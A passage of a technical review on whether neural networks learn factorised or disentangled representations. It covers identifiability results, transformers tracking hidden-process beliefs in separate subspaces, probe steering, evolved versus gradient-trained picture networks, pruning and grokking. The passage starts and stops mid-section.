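All of these models belonged to one family, shared one architecture and learned from fairly simple pictures. The results are a fair assessment of the methods of 2018, but they provide little evidence about other biases. Much of the later work added information, such as the order of video frames, several views of the same scene, or the effects of deliberate changes. Two results from 2026 instead rely on assumptions about the generator.

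### Factors that change different pixels

Matthes, Han and Shen (2026), in *Mechanistic Independence*, define factors by what they change in the data, regardless of how often their values occur together. In the strictest version, two factors a and b are independent if they never affect the same pixel. For a generator g and every pixel n:

(∂gₙ/∂a)(∂gₙ/∂b) = 0

If factor a changes pixels 1 to 3 and factor b changes pixels 4 to 6, rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives two new factors that each change all six pixels. The assumption that a decoder's units affect separate pixels therefore rules out the rotated factors.

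Any decoder that reproduces the data and obeys the same rule is guaranteed to recover the true factors, though their order may differ and each factor may be reversibly recoded. This requires some smoothness conditions, and no true factor can be divisible into smaller independent ones. The factors may be correlated, which the statistical definition of factorisation does not allow.

Shadows, reflections and partly hidden objects break the strict rule because they make two factors affect the same pixel. Matthes and colleagues prove similar guarantees for weaker rules. One of these rules uses a table that marks which factors change which pixels, and requires the true factors to give the table with the fewest marks. If each factor is a single number, this requirement can fail only when factors share more than half of their pixels.

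The strict rule works better for separating objects than for separating an object's properties. It can separate a square from a circle elsewhere in the picture, but the square's colour and shape change many of the same pixels, so a network could satisfy the rule and still mix colour with shape.

The fewest-entries rule is too hard to optimise directly, so Matthes and colleagues instead trained autoencoders with a penalty on outputs that depend on more than one group of units. They used synthetic data with two, three or five factors and varied how much the factors' effects overlapped. The networks recovered the factors when the overlap was small, but training was more likely to end in a poor solution as the overlap grew. The theorem describes the best solution but does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach it.

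### Generators that preserve distances

In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call a representation statistically identifiable if retraining the same kind of network gives the same representation, up to a simple change such as a rotation. They call it structurally identifiable if it also matches the factors that produced the data.

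For consistency, Nelson and colleagues assume that the part of the network after the representation nearly preserves distances, so that equal steps in the code cause roughly equal changes in the output. If it stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, and two trained networks have the same outputs, then their representations agree after the best rotation, reflection and shift to within

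ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where c and Δ do not depend on the network. When L is zero, the match is exact. The bound loosens quickly, however, because the square root is already 0.14 at L = 0.01 and 0.46 at L = 0.1.

Independent component analysis (ICA) can then remove the remaining rotation. A mixture of independent variables usually has a distribution closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves do, so ICA searches for the directions along which the data are least bell-shaped.

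Recovering the correct factors requires stronger assumptions. The factors must be independent and must not have bell-curve distributions, the generator must nearly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must rebuild its inputs perfectly. ICA then recovers each factor with limited error, though it can't determine the factors' order or signs. These assumptions avoid the impossibility theorem in two ways. Because the factors don't have bell-curve distributions, a plain rotation changes their statistics in a way that ICA can detect. ICA can't detect the more elaborate scrambling through percentiles, but that scrambling bends and stretches the space of factors, so a generator that used it would no longer nearly preserve distances.

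Nelson and colleagues tested this on four datasets by training plain autoencoders, with no penalty for disentanglement, and applying ICA to the codes. ICA raised average modularity from 0.39 to 0.65, above the β-VAE's 0.59, but the β-VAE was better at confining each factor to a single unit (0.55 against 0.40). On the one dataset of real photographs, which show a robot arm, the two methods had about equal modularity, and β-TCVAE beat both. Nelson and colleagues used labels to select the settings for every method, so the comparison does not solve the problem of choosing a model without them. They also acknowledge that the distance assumption is hard to check directly.

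### Factors with uneven effects

Gupta and colleagues' pictures do not meet this assumption, because the effect of hue was uneven. It grows with an object's size, and their largest object was twice the size of the smallest, so the effect was twice as large for the largest object as for the smallest.

Nelson and colleagues had considered a related case. Sliding a square sideways preserves distances, because every small step changes the same number of pixels. If the square's size also varies, equal steps no longer change the same number of pixels, but the number stays within a fixed bound if the range of sizes is limited. The guarantee is therefore weaker, but it still holds. Hue causes a further difficulty because it is circular. The theorem requires independent variables, and the cosine and sine of a hue are not independent.

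Gupta and colleagues' own method, FactoMap, makes the much stronger assumption that the researcher already knows the shape of the space of factors. For hue and size, they supply a grid of 800 points on a cone. Hue runs around the cone and size runs along it, with the cone widening as size increases. Each point holds a prototype picture. During training, the program finds the prototype closest to each example, then moves that prototype and its neighbours on the cone towards the example.

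No theorem guarantees that FactoMap recovers the factors. In tests on 100,000 pictures, the cone separated hue and size better than a flat grid or a cylinder, whose rings are all the same width. In a simpler test with hue alone, two almost identical hues ended up at opposite ends of a line of 40 prototypes, but were neighbours on a ring.

These tests involved at most two factors, and the only competing method was the β-VAE, so they do not show how an autoencoder followed by ICA would perform. They do show another failure that an overall score hides. A β-VAE trained on all five varying factors of dSprites had a modularity of 0.82, but when Gupta and colleagues varied only size and orientation, only one unit was active, and it encoded size. That subset had only 240 pictures, so its exact scores are unreliable, but no unit encoded orientation.

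### Networks that nobody trained to disentangle

The impossibility theorem proves that for any method that learns from unlabelled data, there is a possible world in which its code is entangled. It does not prove that ordinary training cannot produce factorised codes. The proof covers any kind of learner, so it applies just as much to an animal that learns only from unlabelled sights and sounds. If brains do factorise the world, they must have suitable biases or extra information, and the theorem does not rule out artificial networks having them too.

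The theorem implies that a network can model its data perfectly and still have an entangled code, so neither a low loss nor a larger dataset is evidence of factorisation. Anyone who expects a trained network to learn a factorised code has to explain what in its architecture, training or data favours one.

Many networks also receive more than unlabelled examples. Image classifiers get labels, and game-playing agents observe the effects of their actions. Locatello and colleagues recommended studying settings like these, because the extra information can distinguish between sets of underlying factors that would produce the same still images.

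The theorem's implications also depend on the definition of "factorised". In the bell-curve case, a rotated code still has an orthogonal subspace for each factor, so the theorem is a problem only for the strict definition, one factor per unit. Scrambling through percentiles is a more serious problem because it can bend the factors so that no straight directions separate them.

Nelson and colleagues measured how consistent ordinary networks are by comparing pairs that differed only in their random seed. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average mismatch was 21.9% of the width of the representation when the units could only be reordered, and 15.0% when a rotation was allowed. For two image classifiers, the figures were 38.2% and 20.6%. Applying independent component analysis (ICA) to each network separately achieved 25% of the reduction from rotation for the language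 models and 40% for the classifiers. Separately trained networks are therefore more alike than their individual units suggest, although this consistency does not show that either network has found the true factors.

A more practical test used OpenPhenom, a large network trained to fill in missing parts of microscope images of cells. In such images, differences between genes are mixed up with differences between laboratory batches. Nelson and colleagues trained a classifier to detect from the network's codes whether a given gene had been disrupted, and tested it on batches not used in training. For the gene MTOR, the classifier scored 0.663 with the original codes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whitening, which removes correlations and equalises spreads, raised the score to 0.690, and ICA raised it to 0.705. Across six genes, ICA scored 0.004 to 0.025 higher than whitening alone, a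 consistent but small gain.

The plain autoencoders are better evidence against the sceptic, because the true factors of their pictures are known. ICA only stretches and rotates a code, so it cannot undo nonlinear mixing of the factors. It raised modularity from 0.39 to 0.65, so the autoencoders must already have had partly separate directions for the factors, though this was not visible in their individual units.

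## Whether transformers represent independent parts separately

The autoencoders in the last section learned from separate pictures. A language model learns to predict the next token in a sequence, and the order of the tokens carries extra information about what produced them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of training leads to a factorised code. They combined the outputs of five hidden factors into a single stream of tokens and trained small transformers on it. Nothing in the data marked the factors, but the researchers had written the generator, so they could calculate beforehand what a joint code and a factorised code would each look like.

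### Beliefs about a hidden process

Each factor is a small random process with a hidden state. One type, called Mess3, is a hidden Markov model with three states and three outputs. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the output that matches its state with probability 0.6 or each of the other two outputs with probability 0.2.

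An observer who knows these rules but sees only the outputs can work out how likely each state is. At the start, the three probabilities are equal. An output of 0 changes them to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). If another 0 follows, they become (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), but if a 1 follows, they become (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). This list of probabilities is the observer's belief, and the rule for updating it is

η′ = ηTₓ / (ηTₓ1)

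Here η is the old belief, written as a row of numbers, and Tₓ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x. The 1 at the end is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Shai and colleagues call η the predictive vector, because it contains everything the past reveals about the future. Two histories with the same predictive vector lead to the same predictions for all later outputs. The term also covers processes whose vectors are not lists of probabilities. One example is Bloch Walk, a process from quantum physics that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can reproduce.

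Since the three probabilities for Mess3 add up to one, each belief is a point in a triangle. The points for all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on Mess3 alone and found a plane in its 64-dimensional residual stream that contained nearly the same fractal.

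They also trained a transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then their "exclusive or". In this process, different beliefs often give the same probabilities for the next token, so a network could predict the next token as well as possible without representing those beliefs differently. The transformer did represent them differently, and distances between its representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The match appeared only when they combined the activity of all layers, because the last layer had lost some of the distinctions.

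### Counting dimensions

An observer tracking several hidden factors can hold one joint belief about all of them or a separate belief about each. For two switches, A and B, a joint belief has four probabilities, for on–on, on–off, off–on and off–off. These add up to one, so only three can vary freely. Separate beliefs need two numbers, the probability that A is on and the probability that B is on.

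In general, if the factors have d₁, d₂, …, d_N states, the two codes vary in this many dimensions:

joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

factorised: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

Representing two factors with three states each takes eight dimensions if they are represented jointly and four if they are represented separately, as with the coloured shapes earlier. For ten such factors, the numbers are 59,048 and 20.

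The smaller code loses information when the switches are not independent. If A is on with probability 0.8 and B, independently, with probability 0.3, the joint belief is (0.24, 0.56, 0.06, 0.14), and an observer who kept only 0.8 and 0.3 could recover all four numbers by multiplication. Now suppose the switches are either both on or both off, with equal probability. The joint belief is (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), but the separate beliefs are 0.5 and 0.5, and multiplying them gives 0.25 for every combination. This loses one bit of information, the fact that the switches match. If the observer later learns that A is on, the joint belief implies that B is certainly on too, but the separate beliefs still give B a probability of 0.5.

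Whether this happens depends on what the tokens reveal. If each token gives separate evidence about A and about B, beliefs that start out independent stay independent. If a token reveals only that the switches match, it turns four equally likely combinations into the lossy case above. Shai and colleagues call factors conditionally independent when the update for every token splits into one update per factor:

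Tₓ = T₁,ₓ ⊗ T₂,ₓ ⊗ … ⊗ T_N,ₓ

The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of one table multiplies every entry of the next. The factors can still influence one another, as long as the influence passes through something the observer sees. For example, A's output could determine how often B switches. The observer sees that output, so they know which rule applied to B and can update the two beliefs separately.

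Under this condition, neither the factorised code nor the joint code loses information. A network with enough capacity could use either, so only an experiment can show which one training produces.

### Five factors in one stream of tokens

Shai and colleagues used three Mess3 processes, with three possible outputs each, and two Bloch Walks, with four each. Each combination of five outputs, one from each process, became a single token, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens, plus one to mark the start of a sequence. A token's number doesn't show which outputs it combines. Tokens 200 and 308, for instance, share four of their five outputs, but the network receives them as two different symbols. The main transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 120 dimensions, and it learned from sequences of eight tokens.

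Each of the five factors has a predictive vector of three numbers, two of which can vary independently. The joint code should therefore vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and the factorised code in 5 × 2 = 10. After training, a linear regression could read all five vectors from the network's activity. A joint code would be just as readable, so the researchers also counted how many dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the activity. The number was about 100 at the start of training, fell below 10 early on, then rose slightly and levelled off at 11.

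That figure should be compared with about 135, the number of dimensions the joint code needs by the same 95% measure, rather than with 242, because some of the joint code's dimensions hardly vary. The main network had only 120 dimensions, so it could not have held the joint code. Larger transformers, with up to 480 dimensions, provide stronger evidence because they had ample room for the joint code and still used close to the number of dimensions predicted for a factorised one. Sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results.

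Shai and colleagues also ran what they call a vary-one test, because a low dimension count does not prove that each factor has its own subspace. They generated sequences in which one factor's outputs changed while the other four factors' stayed fixed, and found the directions in which the network's activity varied. Repeating this for each factor gave five sets of directions. At the 95% level, the five sets had 14 dimensions in total, and all the data together had 12. This small difference means that the subspaces shared some directions. The two Bloch Walk factors also spread over up to four dimensions each, rather than the predicted two.

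Matching totals indicate only that the subspaces share no directions, although Shai and colleagues treat them as a sign of orthogonality. Two lines that cross at 45 degrees span two dimensions, just as perpendicular lines do. A second measure is more informative because it depends on the angles between the subspaces. It runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 when one contains the other, and would be 0.5 for the two lines at 45 degrees. When calculated for the two main directions of each factor, it dropped sharply during training for all ten pairs. The subspaces were therefore close to orthogonal, but not exactly so.

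The separation began before the first layer. In the trained network, the embedding (the table of initial token vectors) had about 12 important dimensions. Recording the five outputs separately takes 12, because the three outputs with three possible values need two dimensions each and the two with four possible values need three each. The network had in effect learned that tokens such as 200 and 308 share parts. It could learn this only from how tokens follow one another, because tokens that share an output carry the same evidence about the factor that produced it.

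In another experiment, the factors formed a chain in which each factor's behaviour depended on the previous factor's output. The factors were no longer independent, but they were still conditionally independent, and the count fell to ten.

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a memory forward, also showed some preference for factorising, but it was less sharp than in transformers. A simple recurrent network with 32 units matched the transformer, with about ten dimensions covering 95% of the variance. With 64 units, it used about 16. Even with 32 units, an LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, spread its variance over more dimensions than the simple network of the same size. But a recurrent network with 256 units, enough for the full joint code, still stayed closer to the factorised prediction than to the joint one.

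These experiments contradict the general sceptical claim. Gradient descent can produce factorised codes, at least in the subspace sense, without any penalty or architecture designed to encourage them.

The set-up makes factorising unusually easy, however, because each token combines five outputs, one per factor, and words in ordinary text rarely divide this way. When the factors are independent, a token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its five outputs, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum of five terms. A transformer's final scores act as logarithms of probabilities, and the network computes them with a linear step, so five separate subspaces can each contribute one term. Shai and colleagues took most of their measurements just before this step.

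Shai and colleagues also note that each factor's predictive vector corresponds exactly to the probabilities of its next output, so a network that factorised only its next-token predictions would have produced the same geometry. Related work suggests that transformers also represent information about the hidden states beyond what those predictions contain. In *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai trained transformers on sequences that each came from one of two Mess3 processes. The correct belief covers both which process is active and what state it is in, and varies in five dimensions, while the next-token probabilities vary in only two. A linear map recovered the full belief from new sequences with an R² of about 0.985, against 0.45 for an untrained network. But the two processes never ran at the same time, so this did not test factorising. The geometry was also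 cleanest when training began from small weights, so the architecture alone does not determine it.

### Noise and the order of learning

Shai and colleagues then deliberately made the factorised code inaccurate by replacing a fraction ε of the tokens with random ones. In the two-switch example, suppose each switch is equally likely to be on or off and each token names both positions, but half of the tokens are replaced by one of the four possible tokens at random. After the token "on–on", the joint belief is (0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125). Each switch is on with probability 0.75, but multiplying these probabilities gives 0.56 for on–on rather than 0.625. The beliefs about the two switches are correlated because the observer can't tell whether the token was genuine. If A turns out to be off, the token must have been random, so it gives no evidence about B either.

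The researchers tried values of ε from 0.001 to 0.5. In every case, the network's activity collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, then expanded as further training reduced the loss. Up to ε = 0.05, the final code hardly differed from the one learned without noise. At the highest noise levels it used many more dimensions, although the spread of variance was still closer to the factorised prediction than to the joint one.

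Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factorising, since the networks settled on a factorised code even when a larger one would have predicted better. The timing fits this conclusion, but it also fits a more general tendency to learn simpler patterns first. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, trained a small transformer on Wikipedia text and tested it on artificial copies of the text that preserved only interactions among a limited number of tokens. On the simplest copies it stopped improving after about 60 passes through the data, while on copies with more complex interactions it continued to improve. Correlations between factors are also more complex than the factors themselves, and learning them can improve prediction very little. In the noisy switch example, ignoring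 them loses only 0.07 bits, compared with a whole bit when the switches always match. A network that learns the most useful patterns first would learn the separate factors early and their correlations late, even if it had no preference for separate subspaces.

*Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how networks change during training, suggests that networks may just learn frequent patterns first rather than favouring simple ones, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent in nature or in the data people collect. In all of the noisy runs, the five factors were still the source of everything predictable in the data. A stricter test would use data in which two factors are informative only in combination. If a network still began with a factorised code when trained on such data, its architecture or training method would be the more likely explanation.

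### Reading a factor and using it

Shai and colleagues measured the networks' activity but did not change it. They suspect that later layers use the separate subspaces, since the separation is already present in the embedding. Confirming this would require changing the activity within one factor's subspace and checking that only the predictions for that factor change.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran a similar test on the 2024 transformer trained on a single Mess3 process. A probe fitted by ordinary linear regression recovered the belief almost perfectly (mean squared error about 0.0001), but using it to change the belief barely moved the network's output. Over 90% of the probe's weight was on a direction in which the activity hardly varied. A second probe, fitted with a penalty on large weights, recovered the belief less accurately (error 0.004), but using it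 to change the belief shifted the output much as the theory predicts. The error in the output was about a hundred times smaller than with the first probe.

The network therefore did use its belief about the single process, although the probe that read this belief most accurately misidentified where it was represented. The regressions on the five-factor networks may have the same problem, because Shai and colleagues chose the regression settings by how accurately they read the factors. This is less of a concern for the dimension counts and the vary-one test, which depend on the directions where activity varies most.

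In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for the factors in a nearly identical system without using labels to locate them. The data again came from three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks, and the transformer had three layers. Levinson trained a sparse autoencoder on the transformer's activity, grouped the resulting features by direction, and found one group for each factor. The groups predicted the factors with an average R² of 0.61 (range 0.31 to 0.89). However, Levinson reported results for the settings that worked best, and identifying those settings requires knowing the true factors.

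Levinson also found that the directions that best showed one factor often showed another, and described the factors as entangled. This is compatible with the near-orthogonal subspaces that Shai and colleagues found, because Levinson looked at an earlier layer and used principal components, which can mix two factors that cause similar amounts of variance even if their subspaces are orthogonal.

### Larger models and natural text

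Shai and colleagues call it "plausible" that their hypothesis extends to larger models. They argue that a model trained on an enormous range of text has to track so many factors that a joint code for them would not fit in its residual stream. A joint code for twenty factors with three states each would need about 3.5 billion dimensions, and the residual streams of large models have tens of thousands at most.

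A model without a complete joint code could still give related factors a joint code and keep unrelated ones separate. Ten three-state factors grouped into five pairs would need 5 × 8 = 40 dimensions, which is twice the fully factorised number but still far fewer than a complete joint code would need. The code would also preserve the correlations within each pair. Many factors in real text are correlated. For example, a document's topic is a good guide to its tone. A large model may also have too many factors to give each one an orthogonal subspace, and would then have to store some of them along overlapping directions.

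The experiments also differ from language in ways that network width doesn't capture. The data had five factors, each of which affected every token. The researchers had to know all five in advance to run the regressions and the vary-one test, and nobody has such a list for English. Kumar and colleagues found much less orderly mechanisms in networks trained to reproduce images, so the result may not hold for other kinds of training.

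*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary-looking documents while a program nudged its activity in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. About every 20 tokens, the active direction changed to one of its neighbours. A new transformer with 110 million parameters, trained only on the documents, identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text had been made.

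A linear readout of the transformer's full belief reached an R² of 0.49. Another transformer, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving round the ring, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the direction in the recent text, and only a small part from learning the order of the directions.

This result extends belief tracking to natural-looking text, but the text had only one planted variable, so it could not test factorisation. Levinson also searched for similar structures in Gemma-2-9B, a large language model from Google, without planting any variables. Of 13 candidate groups of features, five predicted the next token better as a group than any of their single features did. Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary because the true hidden states are unknown. The test also did not examine whether different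 factors have orthogonal subspaces. Jerpelea proposes planting several variables in the same text as a next step. Researchers could then repeat the dimension count and the vary-one test on data much closer to language.

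## Whether gradient descent leaves mechanisms duplicated and entangled

The five-factor transformers kept their factors in nearly separate subspaces, but a network's activity can be orderly even when the mechanisms that produce it are not. Kumar and colleagues expect ordinary training to produce what they call a fractured entangled representation. In a fractured representation, one concept has several disconnected mechanisms. In an entangled one, mechanisms that should be independent affect one another. For example, the weights that set a person's hair colour in an image generator might also alter the leaves in the background.

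The hypothesis covers what Kumar and colleagues call conventional SGD, gradient descent on a fixed architecture towards a single fixed target. They don't claim that gradient descent always causes the problem, and they expect other methods to cause it too when those methods are aimed at a single fixed target.

### Networks that draw one picture

The main evidence comes from networks small enough to inspect completely. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) draws a single picture, pixel by pixel. It takes a pixel's coordinates x and y, the pixel's distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Plotting one hidden neuron's activity at every pixel produces another picture, which shows everything that neuron does. A language model has far too many possible inputs to inspect this way.

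CPPNs mix several kinds of neuron, including ones that compute sines and bell curves, which makes some regularities easy to build. For example, a bell-curve neuron that computes 2e^(−x²) − 1 outputs 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If later neurons receive x only through this neuron, they get the same inputs at matching points on the left and right, so the image is symmetrical. One weight can then set the size of both eyes in a face. Another network could draw the same face with separate groups of neurons for the left and right halves. It would have to learn each eye separately, and changing one eye would not change the other.

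In the late 2000s, a website called Picbreeder let people breed such pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each drawn by its own network, and chose one or more as parents. The site combined and randomly altered the parents' networks to make the next generation. It used a variant of an algorithm called NEAT, which starts with small networks and occasionally adds neurons and connections. Visitors could publish their pictures for others to breed from. Nobody set an overall target, but visitors discovered thousands of interesting pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

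### Two networks for one skull

Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to draw the skull that Picbreeder's visitors had found. Gradient descent had failed to learn the skull in all three attempts on the evolved network's original, irregular wiring, so they first rearranged that network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. The second network had the same layers and kinds of neuron as the rearranged one but started from random weights. After 100,000 training steps, each using all 65,536 pixels, it drew a skull that looked identical to the original.

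In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared early in the neurons' pictures and persisted through the layers. Separate neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network had only 24 distinct pictures, since many neurons just copied a value forward to a later layer. The trained network had many more distinct pictures, often with fine, irregular detail that looked nothing like a skull. The left and right halves of its pictures did not match until the output layer.

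The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. One weight in the evolved network controlled how far the skull's mouth opened, and another made it wink. In the trained network, changing one weight distorted the skull in meaningless ways and almost always broke its symmetry. Results for the butterfly and the apple were similar. In the evolved apple network, one weight changed the stem's angle, while in the trained one, a weight that changed the size of the fruit also changed the stem. Networks built only from ReLU units were disorganised too.

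All of this depends on judging pictures by eye, because Kumar and colleagues did not score the sweeps numerically. They displayed typical examples that showed both methods at their best, and they published the full set.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network has orderly features along directions that don't match its individual neurons, as in the rotated code for coloured shapes. They applied principal component analysis to each layer's activity and drew a picture for each direction it found. These pictures were slightly more orderly than those for individual neurons but much less orderly than the evolved network's. They also varied weights along random directions, which is equivalent to varying a single weight in a randomly rotated version of the layer. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways and kept its symmetry, while the trained skull still became distorted.

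There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that rotation explains the missing symmetry. A rotation replaces each neuron's picture with a weighted sum of the pictures in its layer. A weighted sum of symmetrical pictures is always symmetrical, so rotating a fully symmetrical layer can't produce the lopsided patterns. The evidence that the network fails to separate parts, such as the eyes from the mouth, is weaker. Random directions would mix the parts even in a well-organised network, so these sweeps can't rule out another direction that moves only the mouth.

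### What Picbreeder's networks had in their favour

Kumar and colleagues think the evolved skull is well organised largely because of the order in which its features appeared. Its ancestors became symmetrical between steps 20 and 36 of the lineage, well before any of them looked like a skull, and a face with eyes and a mouth came next. Later changes built on that symmetry. Gradient descent instead moved directly towards the finished picture and learned the two halves separately. They suggest that language models face a similar problem because they are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model might develop special arithmetic for calculus before it has a general method to reuse.

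Evolution alone does not seem to prevent fracture. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm, had to reproduce fixed Picbreeder pictures without human guidance. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks, which hints at fracture. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

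But people also gave the evolved networks information that the trained networks never received. Visitors knew what faces look like and how they vary, and people tend to find symmetry attractive. The trained network saw only one finished skull. The comparison proves that a well-organised network for the skull exists, but it is not a fair test of the two methods, because they did not learn from the same data.

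The weight sweeps also resemble how Picbreeder produced each generation, by randomly changing the parents' networks, including their weights. A lineage in which most such changes ruined the picture would have given visitors little to choose from, so breeding probably favoured networks whose pictures usually survived them. Gradient descent applied no such pressure. This robustness may be the advantage that Kumar and colleagues want networks to have, but it means the sweeps tested the evolved networks on something close to what people had bred them for.

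*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, replace people. This could help show whether human taste is necessary, but the rerun aimed to recreate the conditions for open-ended discovery, not necessarily the quality of the original representations. The paper also points out a bias in Picbreeder's design, which means that some of the organisation came from the designers. In the starting networks, the brightness neuron feeds the neurons for hue and saturation, so colours tend to follow the shapes in the greyscale picture.

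### Depth and wiring

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradient descent could find organised networks given the right architecture. They first kept the wiring pattern of an evolved network, randomised its other weights and retrained it. Some neurons became symmetrical, but the result depended heavily on the training settings.

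They then looked for good wiring without copying an evolved network. Their method, similarity-based pruning, starts with a densely connected network and compares the pictures of the neurons in each layer. When two neurons have pictures that are too alike, it removes one of the neurons at random. It then trains the network further and repeats. For the skull, this cut 5,477 weights to 343 and left neurons with clearer, more symmetrical pictures. Other pruning methods that kept about as many weights did not have this effect, so the choice of connections mattered more than their number.

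Depth was just as important. The skull network was organised with 12 layers, but the structure disappeared with 11 or 13. The best depth varied from picture to picture and tended to be greater for pictures that are hard to compress. Do and colleagues used this relationship to predict the best depth for new pictures, allowing an error of up to six layers either way. This narrows the search, but it isn't precise enough when a single layer can determine whether the structure appears.

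The pruning method also produced some structure in networks that drew a car, a cat and a photographed butterfly. It worked only partly on a scene with a cube and a sphere. When one network had to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, no organised structure appeared.

Do and colleagues also gave each network a score. They changed each non-zero weight by a fixed amount and had a vision-language model judge the new picture. The score is the fraction of weights that passed. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on the skull, the butterfly and the apple. In the results table, the scores that appear to be for similarity-based pruning range from 0.05 to 0.28 across its three optimiser settings, and they rise as the optimiser improves. On those figures, most weights failed the test even in the best pruned network.

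However, it is unclear what counts as a pass. According to the main text, a weight passes if the picture still shows the same object after the change. But under the prompt in the appendix, the judge decides almost the opposite, whether the new picture shows a meaningful change, such as a part appearing or changing shape. A weight with no effect would pass under the main text's rule, and a weight that turned the skull into something else would pass under the appendix's prompt if "yes" counts as a pass. The score is therefore useful mainly as a supplement to the neurons' pictures, which Do and colleagues say it agrees with.

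The paper also offers a theory of why the right size is so narrow. Suppose a task has P parts, each of which combines two inputs. The ideal network is then 2P neurons wide and log₂(P + 1) layers deep, rounded up, or six neurons and two layers for three parts. Larger networks have more ways to spread each part over redundant neurons. The share of all successful networks with width W and depth L that are organised is at most

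W! / ((W − P)! × W^(P(L−1)))

This limit shrinks rapidly as W grows. In a small test with three stripe patterns, organised networks were indeed most common at width six and rarer in wider networks. The test was easier than drawing a skull, though, because each input already listed which stripes to include, with one number per stripe.

The theory is less convincing about why gradient descent succeeds at the ideal size. One of its explanations is that almost every successful network of that size is organised, so training has almost no other solutions to find. But for three parts, the formula caps the organised share at 120/216, or 56%, and the paper's own table of predictions gives 0.26%.

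### A learned penalty for irregular activity

Sheppard and colleagues, who include two authors of the original hypothesis, changed the training signal instead of the architecture. They reward their main network for activity that a small companion autoencoder can rebuild from a narrow bottleneck, in most cases just two numbers wide. The main network minimises

task loss + λ × rebuilding error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Activity that follows a simple pattern is easier to rebuild, so the penalty favours regularity. The researchers rescale the activity first, so that the main network can't lower the penalty just by making all its values smaller. They also train the companion only on the activity it already rebuilds best. If it adapted to irregular activity as well, the main network would have less reason to become regular.

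For the butterfly, successful runs produced more symmetrical neurons than ordinary training did, but drew its small body slightly less accurately. The quality varied with the random seed.

A test on division modulo 97 gave clearer results. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around after 96, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. There are 9,312 problems, and a two-layer transformer trained on half of them. Networks usually learn the training problems quickly but fail on the others for a long time before suddenly improving, which is called grokking. In one typical run with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the transformer learned the training half in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve the rest. Sheppard and colleagues ran each method with eight random seeds and recorded when accuracy on the unseen half reached 99%.

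| Training method | Median steps to 99% | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay alone | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and the learned penalty on attention | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Neither | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| The learned penalty on attention alone | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |

The fastest version of the learned penalty made training about 114 times faster without weight decay, and about 12 times faster when both runs used weight decay. Applying the penalty to the ordinary units instead of attention, with weight decay, made training two to three times faster.

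In one version, a companion with fixed random weights still made training about three times faster, so learning what regular activity looks like explains only part of the benefit. The rest may arise because any narrow bottleneck encourages the network to treat different problems alike. The figures count the main network's steps but not the computation used to train the companion. The fastest version needs a fixed slot for every possible input, so it would not work for ordinary language without major changes.

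The control runs are evidence against a strong form of the hypothesis. On this task, all eight networks trained conventionally, with neither penalty, were slow to generalise but eventually solved almost all of the unseen problems, which they could not have done by memorising the training half. In the run that the researchers examined closely, which used weight decay, regular patterns had been forming gradually before accuracy on unseen problems rose.

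### Whether one picture is enough evidence

Modular division gives a network thousands of problems that follow one rule, whereas the skull is a tiny dataset, and every pixel of it is in the training set. A network that stores the skull's two halves separately can therefore reach the same loss as one that uses a single mechanism for both, and there are no unseen pixels on which to test for the difference.

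Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the result might change with more data. They suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, eight and eventually trillions, to see whether it comes to represent symmetry only once. The three-picture network from Do and colleagues is only a limited test of this, because it had to draw three different objects rather than many versions of the same one.

More data would not completely answer Kumar and colleagues' concern. Even if fracture disappears from familiar subjects, they expect it to be worst for new scientific ideas and new kinds of art, which are by definition rare in the training data.

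### Language models at the edge of knowledge

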